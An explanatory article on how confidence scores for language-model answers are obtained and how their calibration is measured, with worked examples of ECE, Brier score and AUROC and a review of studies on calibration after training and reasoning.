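### What a report should disclose

A reader can interpret a hallucination rate only if the report discloses:

- the exact model version, its reasoning setting, any search engine or other tools, and the share of answers from a fallback model
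- the number of questions, how the tester chose them, and whether developers could have trained on them
- the definition of an error, and the numbers of correct, partly correct and wrong answers and abstentions, so that readers can use the denominator they need
- the grader and its instructions, its sensitivity and specificity against careful human marking, and the size of that check
- the estimated share of questions with a faulty answer key
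- a confidence interval, and the reason for any change to a figure already published

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on AI testing at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that explaining such changes should become an industry norm. The grader's specificity and the number of questions matter especially for models with low error rates, because low specificity or too few questions can make a rate of 2% indistinguishable from one of 4%. OpenAI could disclose everything on this list without publishing its users' conversations, which it has good reason to keep private.

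## How is a model's confidence obtained?

Testing calibration requires a confidence score for every answer as well as a grade. The confidence score can come from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, from asking the model about its answer, from agreement among repeated answers, or from a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. These methods require different kinds of access to the model and can give very different scores for the same answer.

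### Token probabilities

This score takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes token probabilities to generate the answer. Their product shrinks as answers get longer, so testers often use the geometric mean instead, which is the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens. For the three tokens of Ines Halvorsen's phone number in the first section, it is the cube root of 0.216, or 0.6. Some studies report perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean, so either can be calculated from the other.

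Token probabilities depend on wording as well as facts. A model asked where Ines was born might answer Bergen 90% of the time, but divide that probability among "Bergen", "She was born in Bergen" and dozens of other phrasings. Each phrasing would then have a low probability, even though the model rarely names another city.

Many commercial services also withhold token probabilities. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock as examples.

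### Asking the model about its answer

A tester can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of the token "True", a score called P(True). This avoids most of the wording problem because the score comes from a single token, but it still requires token probabilities and adds a second short run of the model.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence, such as "80% sure". This works with any chatbot and adds only a few tokens to the response. But models tend to state the same few numbers. When Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label the sentiment of sentences, it used only eight different confidence values and stated exactly 95% more than half the time. A developer who wants to withhold doubtful labels therefore has few thresholds to choose from. One threshold withheld 23.6% of the labels and left the rest 97.9% accurate,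 and the next available one withheld 39.7%.

Merdjanovska and colleagues get finer scores by combining the stated digits with their token probabilities:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Each sum runs over the digits d from 0 to 9. Suppose the model writes "95%", with probabilities of 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 8 as the tens digit, and 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0 as the units digit. The tens contribute 87 and the units 4, so the combined confidence is 91%. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is an approximation.

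On the sentiment task, the combined method produced 630 different confidence values instead of eight, and the developer could reach 98% accuracy by withholding 28.1% of the labels. Across four labelling tasks, Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged the accuracy of the remaining labels as they withheld more and more of the least confident ones. The combined method raised this average from 71.3% with plain stated confidence to 73.6%, at no extra cost. Averaging the stated confidence from four separate responses gave 73.4% at four times the cost.

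The improvement in AUROC was smaller, from 0.661 to 0.670, so the main benefit is the choice of thresholds. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, and random scores would give 0.5. The method also needs token probabilities, so it loses the chief advantage of stated confidence.

Models can state their confidence in words instead of numbers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* reports that this worked better than stated numbers or token probabilities on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

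### Agreement among repeated answers

A tester can also ask the same question several times, with sampling, and measure how often the answers agree. This needs only the text of the answers, but the tester has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same. Semantic entropy does this by grouping answers by meaning:

1. Sample ten answers to a question, such as "Where was Ines Halvorsen born?"
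2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other. "Bergen" and "She was born in Bergen" go together, but "Norway" would need its own group, because being born in Bergen implies being born in Norway and the reverse is false.
3. Calculate each group's share of the answers. If seven answers name Bergen, two Oslo and one Stavanger, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.
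4. Calculate the entropy of the shares.

With p for each share and ln for the natural logarithm, the entropy is:

−Σ p ln p = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

The entropy of ten answers is zero if they all agree and 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if they all differ, so higher entropy means lower confidence. If the tester didn't first group the answers by meaning, ten different ways of writing "Bergen" would also score 2.30. Entropy isn't a probability, so a tester can use it to rank answers but has to convert it to a percentage before checking calibration.

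Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) made the method widely known in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their main version adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each group, while a simpler version counts answers as above and performed about as well. They tested six open models on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and simple mathematics. For each question, they also generated one answer at a low temperature and checked whether semantic entropy could predict if that answer was wrong.

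Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set. The average was 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for an entropy based on wording, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations.

The grouping step can cause false alarms. One question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

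Long responses are harder to compare, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Semantic entropy again predicted errors better than either P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

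### When a model repeats the same mistake

If all ten answers wrongly place Ines's birth in Oslo, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten correctly named Bergen. The method measures only how much a model's answers vary, so it cannot show whether a consistent answer is true. Farquhar and colleagues say they aim to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and exclude errors that a model has learned from its training data.

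Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer. They then tested how well several methods separated right answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions:

| Method | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
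|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy, which measures agreement between answers, follows partly from how Tan and colleagues selected these errors. They chose errors where the answers agreed, so correct answers could hardly agree more. The other three methods don't measure agreement, so their lower scores are better evidence that repeated errors are hard to detect.

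Self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total in larger models, because their number stayed about the same or rose slightly while the number of errors that varied fell. Common misconceptions are a likely source of self-consistent errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often answer wrongly, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers that use the model's activations.

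Reasoning before answering can make a model's wrong answers harder to spot from disagreement, because they match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, keeping everything else about the models the same. On one mathematics test, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one. The chance rose for both models on all five tests. Reasoning also made errors less common, so the models were not less reliable overall. In the smaller model, higher token probabilities went with right answers when reasoning was off but with wrong answers when it was on.

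Errors can also become consistent within a single long response. If a biography wrongly says that Ines was born in Oslo, the text that follows may give her an Oslo school. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim. The later claims were almost four times as numerous.

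A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong in the same way. They then had a second model process the answers and added its activations to the classifier, which raised the AUROC from the 0.79 in the table to 0.87.

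### Classifiers trained on activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. They collect answers that they have already graded, record the activations at one token, and fit a formula such as this one from *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026):

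P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of their weights, and b is a constant. If w·h + b is 1.4 for an answer about Ines, the probe's confidence is 80%.

A probe adds almost no computation per answer, but it requires graded training examples and access to the model's activations, which outsiders have only for open models. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes an alternative that estimates semantic entropy from the activations of a single run. This method takes about a tenth as much computation as sampling but is somewhat less accurate.

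A probe may learn to recognise difficult questions instead of wrong answers. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that the length of a model's reasoning, the form of its answer and the difficulty of the problem all predict whether the answer is right, so a probe can score well using these alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter test that compares right and wrong answers to the same question. Early in the model's reasoning, activations added little to a prediction that already used difficulty, but they could still distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Probes therefore seem to detect something about the answer itself, though their reported scores probably overstate how much.

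### How do the methods compare?

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 17 datasets with the same models, prompts and grading. The table gives average AUROCs on the eight question-answering datasets for two of the models.

| Method | Access needed | Main extra cost | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens | 0.68 | 0.62 |
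| Perplexity | Token probabilities | Almost none | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| True/false question | Token probabilities | One short run | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities, or text for the simpler version | Five more answers | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe (SAPLMA) | Activations | Graded training examples | 0.81 | 0.81 |

In tests by Li and colleagues, semantic entropy did worse than perplexity on question answering for all four main models, despite needing several times as much computation. They used five samples instead of ten, and their datasets included multiple-choice questions, for which grouping answers by meaning helps less. Semantic entropy did better in other tests. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives average AUROCs of 0.773 for semantic entropy and 0.784 for perplexity on three sets of questions with a Llama model, and *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models Using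 Diversion Decoding* (2026) reports about 72% for semantic entropy on 3,600 trivia questions. Semantic entropy is still useful when a tester has only the text of the answers, but these results give little reason to prefer it to perplexity when token probabilities are available.

*The Illusion of Progress* also reports that the average length of several answers predicted errors as well as some more complex methods did, so a new method should at least outperform this average length.

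Li and colleagues trained and tested the probe on different questions from the same dataset, so its lead may not hold on unfamiliar kinds of question, where probes usually do worse. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the probe's AUROC on self-consistent errors fell from 0.79 to 0.73 when its training questions came from another dataset. Methods that use activations can also score poorly. On Llama-3.2-3B, one averaged 0.75 across all the datasets and another 0.57.

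### The same answer after a different prompt

A comparison between stated confidence and token probability can also depend on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave each of five open models all four sets of questions and asked for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then measured the token probability of each answer in different contexts, keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed. The original context was the prompt that had produced the answer, and the bare context was only the question and the word "Answer:".

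The average token score, a geometric mean, was 0.732 in the original context and 0.149 in the bare one. The ranking of the answers changed too. The token score's AUROC was 0.757 in the original context and 0.568 in the bare one, while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both. A researcher's conclusion about which measure better separates right answers from wrong ones would therefore depend on the context used.

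Kim and Kang found a similar effect on expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In the bare context, the ECEs of the two scores differed by 0.304 on average. Changing the context shifted this difference by 0.287. In eight of the 20 combinations, it also reversed which score was better calibrated, by margins too large to attribute to chance.

The average ECE of the token score does not reflect these changes, because it was nearly the same in both contexts (0.309 and 0.308). Token scores were mostly too low in the bare context and too high in the original one. The bare context therefore made models with low accuracy look better calibrated, and the original context usually did the same for models with high accuracy.

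Most of the change came from adding an instruction to give only a short answer, which was enough to remove the advantage of stated confidence in AUROC. Moving the word "Answer:" from the prompt to the start of the model's reply made little difference. A likely reason is that without this instruction, a model tends to begin a full sentence, so a one-word answer has a low probability even if it is right. The effect was much smaller in a multiple-choice format, where the prompt already asked for a single letter.

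The main experiment used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the shift also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion. If a developer will use token probability to decide whether to show an answer, Kim and Kang recommend measuring it after the prompt that produced the answer. A threshold chosen in one context may be far too high or too low in another.

Stated confidence can also depend on how an answer is worded. When Kim and Kang gave the models answers to rate, the models stated 11 percentage points more confidence in a dataset's standard form of an answer than in an accepted alternative. They stated only about 6 points more confidence in the right answer than in another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 68% of these pairs they were no more confident in the right answer.

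### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

A confidence score should stay the same when only the wording changes, and usually change when the answer does. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods of obtaining confidence scores on 11 models and four sets of questions. To measure robustness, they reworded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared the scores of answers that kept the same meaning. A robustness of 0.94 means a score typically varied by about 0.06 between prompts.

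To measure sensitivity, the study sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the confidence scores of the largest and smallest groups, allowing for variation within the largest. If a method gives about 80% confidence to every answer that names Bergen and 77% to one that names Stavanger, its sensitivity for that question is about 0.03.

| Method, on science questions | Robustness | Sensitivity |
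|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Token probability | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| P(True) | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Probe on the answer (SAPLMA) | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| Probe on the question | 0.98 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence hardly changed with either the prompt or the answer. The probe on the question can't respond to the answer, because it reads the model's activations before the answer begins. The probe on the answer responded most to a new answer but was also the least robust to rewording.

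Token probability seems fairly robust to small changes in a prompt's phrasing, but much less robust to changes in the kind of answer the prompt requests. This may explain why the high robustness found by Xia and colleagues seems to contradict Kim and Kang's results. All of Xia and colleagues' prompts demanded a short answer, so they did not test the change of instruction that mattered most in Kim and Kang's experiment.

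Standard tests can miss low sensitivity. Xia and colleagues simulated a score that depended only on the difficulty of each question, not on the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01, which is almost perfect, and an AUROC of 0.83, higher than any result in the comparison by Li and colleagues above. A user could learn from such a score that questions about Ines's birthplace are hard for the model, but "Bergen" and "Oslo" would get the same confidence.

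## How is calibration scored?

To score calibration, a tester needs only the marks from an ordinary test and a confidence score for each answer. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The tester also needs a rule for abstentions. Leaving them out makes a model look better if it declines the hardest questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 200 private four-option questions, therefore counts every refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence.

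### Perfect calibration and the reliability diagram

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. Its overall accuracy is 65%. The model is well calibrated at 60% but overconfident at 90%.

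A reliability diagram shows this as a graph. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal; points below it indicate overconfidence. In the example, one point is on the diagonal and the other is 20 percentage points below. The diagram should also show how many answers each bin contains, because a bin with five answers can be far from the diagonal by chance.

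Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. With n for the number of answers in a bin and N for the total:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For the overconfident model, ECE is 0.5 × |0.7 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report average confidence minus accuracy. Here the difference is 75% − 65%, or 10 percentage points of overconfidence. This signed gap can't replace ECE, because overconfidence on some answers cancels out underconfidence on others.

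### Bins and small samples

Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 81% confidence, of which 89 are right, and 100 at 89%, of which 81 are right. In a single bin from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero even though confidence and accuracy differ by eight percentage points in each group.

Narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because each one has few answers and its accuracy varies by chance. ECE counts every gap as positive, so these chance gaps don't cancel out. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected gap in a bin with n answers and a true accuracy of q is about 0.8 × √(q(1 − q)/n). With 200 answers spread evenly over ten bins, and an accuracy near 65% in each, such a model's ECE would be about 0.085, nearly as high as the overconfident model's 0.10. With 20,000 answers, it would be about 0.0085.

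In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 images and 15 bins of equal width, and the measured ECE was consistently too high. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave less biased results. They recommend two corrections. One subtracts an estimate of the gap that chance produces in each bin, and the other uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises with confidence.

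Other measures avoid fixed bins. Smooth ECE averages over answers with similar confidence and has its own rule for how similar they must be (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, propose sorting the answers by confidence and comparing neighbours. For each answer, the tester subtracts the confidence from 1 if the answer is right or from 0 if it is wrong, then multiplies neighbouring results and averages the products. If the model is overconfident at some level, neighbouring results there tend to both be negative, which makes their product positive. For a calibrated model, the products average zero. This average estimates the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and its expected value is never above the true one. But no method can estimate ECE accurately for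 every possible model, because accuracy could jump up and down between very similar confidence levels.

ECE has another weakness, which more data doesn't fully remove. A model that states 65% confidence in every answer and is right 65% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. On a finite test, this constant model even tends to get a lower ECE than a model whose confidence varies and is perfectly calibrated. With 200 answers and ten bins, chance alone gives the varied model an ECE of about 0.085, while the constant model has all its answers in one bin and an expected ECE of about 0.027. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that the same problem affects the calibration measures in use before theirs. Their alternative splits the confidence scale in two, squares the total gap on each side,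 and averages over all possible splits. Its expected value is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a score that a forecaster can't expect to improve by stating anything other than their true belief. The Brier score is the best-known example. With p for the confidence in an answer, and y equal to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong:

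Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better. If an answer has a probability q of being right and the model states p, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model can change only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 90% gives a worse score of 0.25. With many other reasonable-looking scores, stating the true probability doesn't give the best expected result. If the score were the absolute difference between p and y, stating 70% would give 0.42 on average and stating 100% would give 0.30, so the model would score better by overstating its confidence.

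In the running example, the answers at 90% confidence have an average Brier score of 0.25 and those at 60% have 0.24, so the overconfident model scores 0.245. The constant model scores 0.2275. To see why the constant model does better, the tester can split the score into three parts. With w for each group's share of the answers, p for its confidence, q for its accuracy and a for overall accuracy:

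Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − a)² + a(1 − a)

- The first part is calibration error. It is 0.02 for the overconfident model and 0 for the constant one.
- The second is resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. It is 0.0025 for the overconfident model, whose groups are 70% and 60% accurate, and 0 for the constant one.
- The third is uncertainty, 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 for both. No change to the confidence scores can reduce it.

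A model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence gets a Brier score equal to the uncertainty part. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) therefore treats that score as a benchmark that a useful forecast should beat. The overconfident model doesn't beat it, because its calibration error is larger than its resolution.

For a weather forecaster, uncertainty depends on how often it rains. For a language model, it depends on the model's own accuracy, so a more accurate model can have a lower Brier score without having more useful confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat low Brier scores as good calibration, but their results show the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 with an accuracy of 82.7%, and a human volunteer scored 0.105 with 70.5%. Always stating those accuracies would have scored 0.143 and 0.208. The volunteer's confidence therefore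 improved on the benchmark by 0.103 and Gemini's by only 0.040, although their Brier scores were almost the same. (The volunteer's accuracies on the four equal-sized categories average 66%, not 70.5%, but using 66% would only widen the difference.)

Logarithmic loss is another proper scoring rule. An answer given with confidence p scores −ln p if it is right and −ln(1 − p) if it is wrong, and the scores are averaged over all answers. A wrong answer scores 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and infinity at 100%, whereas its Brier score can never exceed 1. A single wrong answer at 100% would make the average infinite, so testers need to cap confidence just below 100% and report the cap. The overconfident model's logarithmic loss is 0.719, worse than the 0.693 it would get by always stating 50%, but its Brier score of 0.245 is slightly better than the 0.25 it would get that way. The choice between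 the two rules depends on how much a confident mistake should count.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one and counts a tie as half:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ P(tie)

The overconfident model gave 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones, which make 9,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 2,800 pairs (70 × 40), the two tie in 4,500, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 1,800. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (2,800 + 2,250)/9,100, or 0.555. For the constant model every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

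AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If a developer changes every 90% to 70%, the overconfident model becomes perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC stays at 0.555. Some corrections change the order. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) found that replacing each confidence score with the accuracy of its bin gave the lowest ECE but worsened the ranking, probably because all the answers in a bin then have the same score.

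A model can also get a high AUROC without recognising its errors. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a second model judge how much doubt each answer expressed. Small models often failed to follow the instructions, and the judge rated those answers as uncertain. Many of those answers were also wrong, which raised the small models' AUROC.

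An error-coverage curve shows how a model's error rate changes when it answers only the questions on which its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. The overconfident model has an error rate of 35% at full coverage and 30% at half coverage, when it gives only the answers in which it has 90% confidence. The constant model has the same confidence in every answer, so no threshold can separate them, and a random half would still have an error rate of about 35%.

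| Model | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic loss | AUROC | Error rate at half coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident (90% and 60%) | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.719 | 0.555 | 30% |
| Constant (always 65%) | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.647 | 0.5 | 35% |
| Corrected (70% and 60%) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.642 | 0.555 | 30% |

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. In a test with 20 answers, an error on the most confident answer adds almost five times as much to the area as an error on the tenth most confident. On one set of images, the area favoured a classifier that was less accurate and worse at ranking its errors. The confident errors behind this result were mostly on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images,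 so a faulty answer key could distort the measure in the same way.

Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of errors by all questions, including those the model declined. With a for accuracy, the area is then:

(1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The result is the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, averaged over all levels of coverage. It is 0.1625 for the overconfident model and 0.175 for the constant one.

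### Choosing a measure

If a chatbot will show users a figure such as "90% sure", calibration matters most, especially at the confidence levels it often states. The tester should publish a reliability diagram and ECE, along with a Brier score or logarithmic loss to help detect a model that states the same figure every time.

If people will review the least confident answers, only the order of the confidence scores matters. AUROC summarises that order, but the share of errors found in the time available is a more direct measure. A reviewer who can check 100 of the overconfident model's answers would find 40 of its 70 errors by checking the ones given with 60% confidence, and about 35 by choosing at random.

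The most useful figures for deciding when a model should abstain are its coverage and error rate at the threshold the developer will use. Calibration also matters if the threshold is derived from a penalty for wrong answers, such as 75% for a penalty of three points. At that threshold, the overconfident model would give all the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence and average −0.2 points on each (0.7 − 3 × 0.3). The corrected model has the same AUROC but would abstain on everything and score zero.

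### Long answers with many claims

A single confidence score for a long answer can mean either the expected share of claims that are right or the probability that all of them are right. Suppose a biography contains four claims, with confidence scores of 95%, 85%, 65% and 55%. The average is 75%, which is the share of claims that should be right, but the probability that all four are right is only 29% if errors are independent. A tester has to state which meaning applies before checking the score's calibration.

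*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compares calibration for whole responses with calibration for single claims. To score a response, the tester compares its average confidence with the share of its claims that are right. To score the claims, the tester treats each one as a separate answer and applies the formulas above unchanged. If exactly one of the four claims about Ines is wrong, the response looks perfectly calibrated whichever claim it is. But the Brier score for the claims is 0.11 if the wrong one had 55% confidence, and 0.31 if it had 95%.

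The paper reports that models were generally worse calibrated on individual claims than on whole responses. For biographies by Llama-3-8B, with confidence based on agreement among repeated answers, ECE was 0.056 for responses and 0.100 for claims. The Brier score rose much more, from 0.033 to 0.178, partly because of how it is calculated. A response with 60% confidence scores 0 if 60% of its claims are right, but scoring each of those claims separately at 60% confidence gives an average of 0.24.

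AUROC for claims depends on whether the tester compares claims across all responses or only within each one. A model could do well across responses by giving claims about Einstein higher confidence than claims about Ines, and still give right and wrong claims about Ines the same confidence. Amit and colleagues measured both versions on tasks with one exact answer, such as multiplying matrices, so that grading mistakes could not affect the result. When they compared only items within the same answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. The confidence scores would therefore often be little help to a user deciding which claims in a single biography to check first.

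## How well calibrated are current models, and what does training change?

People often merge three claims about calibration, and the evidence supports them to different degrees:

- Pretrained models have calibrated token probabilities. There is good evidence for this in large models answering multiple-choice questions, but not for longer answers.
- Chatbots state calibrated confidence. Some recent models come close on particular tests, but most are overconfident on hard questions.
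- Models abstain when they should. This claim has the weakest support, and it doesn't follow from the other two.

A model that gives Ines Halvorsen's phone number with 30% confidence may be perfectly calibrated, but most users would probably prefer no number.

### Token probabilities before and after later training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested whether models can judge their own answers. The larger models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were in the right format. For open questions, the P(True) score described earlier also worked well on many tasks, and it improved when the model was first shown several of its own sampled answers.

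Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task, but they were poorly calibrated on those tasks.

Pretraining should encourage calibrated probabilities because it minimises logarithmic loss, a proper scoring rule, on the next token. Later training on feedback does not reward the model for keeping those probabilities accurate.

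OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compares the model's calibration before and after this later training, which included human feedback. Using part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, OpenAI compared the probabilities the model gave to options A to D with how often each was right. ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074, so the average gap between probability and accuracy grew from under one percentage point to about seven.

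Tao and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3, a family of open models. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro with three confidence scores: token probability, a number stated by the model, and the doubt that a second model detected in the wording. Post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the pretrained versions on all three scores.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured confidence differently. OpenAI used the probability of a single letter, while Tao and colleagues averaged token probabilities over a whole response, including a short explanation. Tao and colleagues also required every model to write its answer and confidence in a fixed format. Pretrained models tend to follow such instructions badly, so some of the improvement may come from learning to follow them. The evidence that pretrained models are well calibrated therefore mainly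 concerns multiple-choice questions, not open-ended ones such as a question about Ines's phone number.

### Stated confidence changes too little with difficulty

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their confidence on six sets of questions, after publicly registering their analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance exam and when judging supplied answers, about half of which were false. But on easier science and reading questions, every model except the smallest was underconfident.

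Michael and colleagues then built LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they could control. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for each guess. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, but the actual probability was 92.0%.

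Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. A figure such as "nine points overconfident" therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as the models, and the same models could have looked underconfident on an easier mix.

ECE is also hard to compare between models with very different accuracy. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.726 for Kimi K2, which was right 23.3% of the time, and 0.122 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right 75.4% of the time. The paper compares this to the tendency of less able people to overrate themselves the most. But if Kimi K2 was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 96%. A model that always stated 96% confidence would have an ECE of 0.21 at Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy,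 so most of the difference between the two models comes from how often they were right.

Accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate models but poorly calibrated. A reasoning version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters was about 15 points less accurate, yet its confidence scores were among the best by all three methods.

Tao and colleagues also found that models' confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. The average AUROC was more than 10% higher in the first four subjects, which they class as depending more on reasoning than on knowledge. Recalling a private person's birthday or phone number depends only on knowledge, so confidence scores may be less useful for personal data than results from mathematics suggest.

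### Does reasoning improve calibration?

Two of the studies suggest that extended reasoning improves calibration. Qwen3 models can answer with or without it, and Tao and colleagues found that they were better calibrated with it at every size compared. In the representative models they examined closely, reasoning reduced the proportion of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%.

On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues compared five models sold as reasoning models with six ordinary chat models:

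| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Actual probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The two groups guessed about equally well, so accuracy can't explain the difference in calibration. But the chat group included older and smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence hardly changed with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are a fairer comparison because they were built on the same pretrained model. R1, the reasoning model, had an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.124 for V3.

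Damani and colleagues (2025) report the opposite effect in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They found that the usual reinforcement learning method for training models to reason harms calibration. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn a reward more likely, and this method rewards only right answers.

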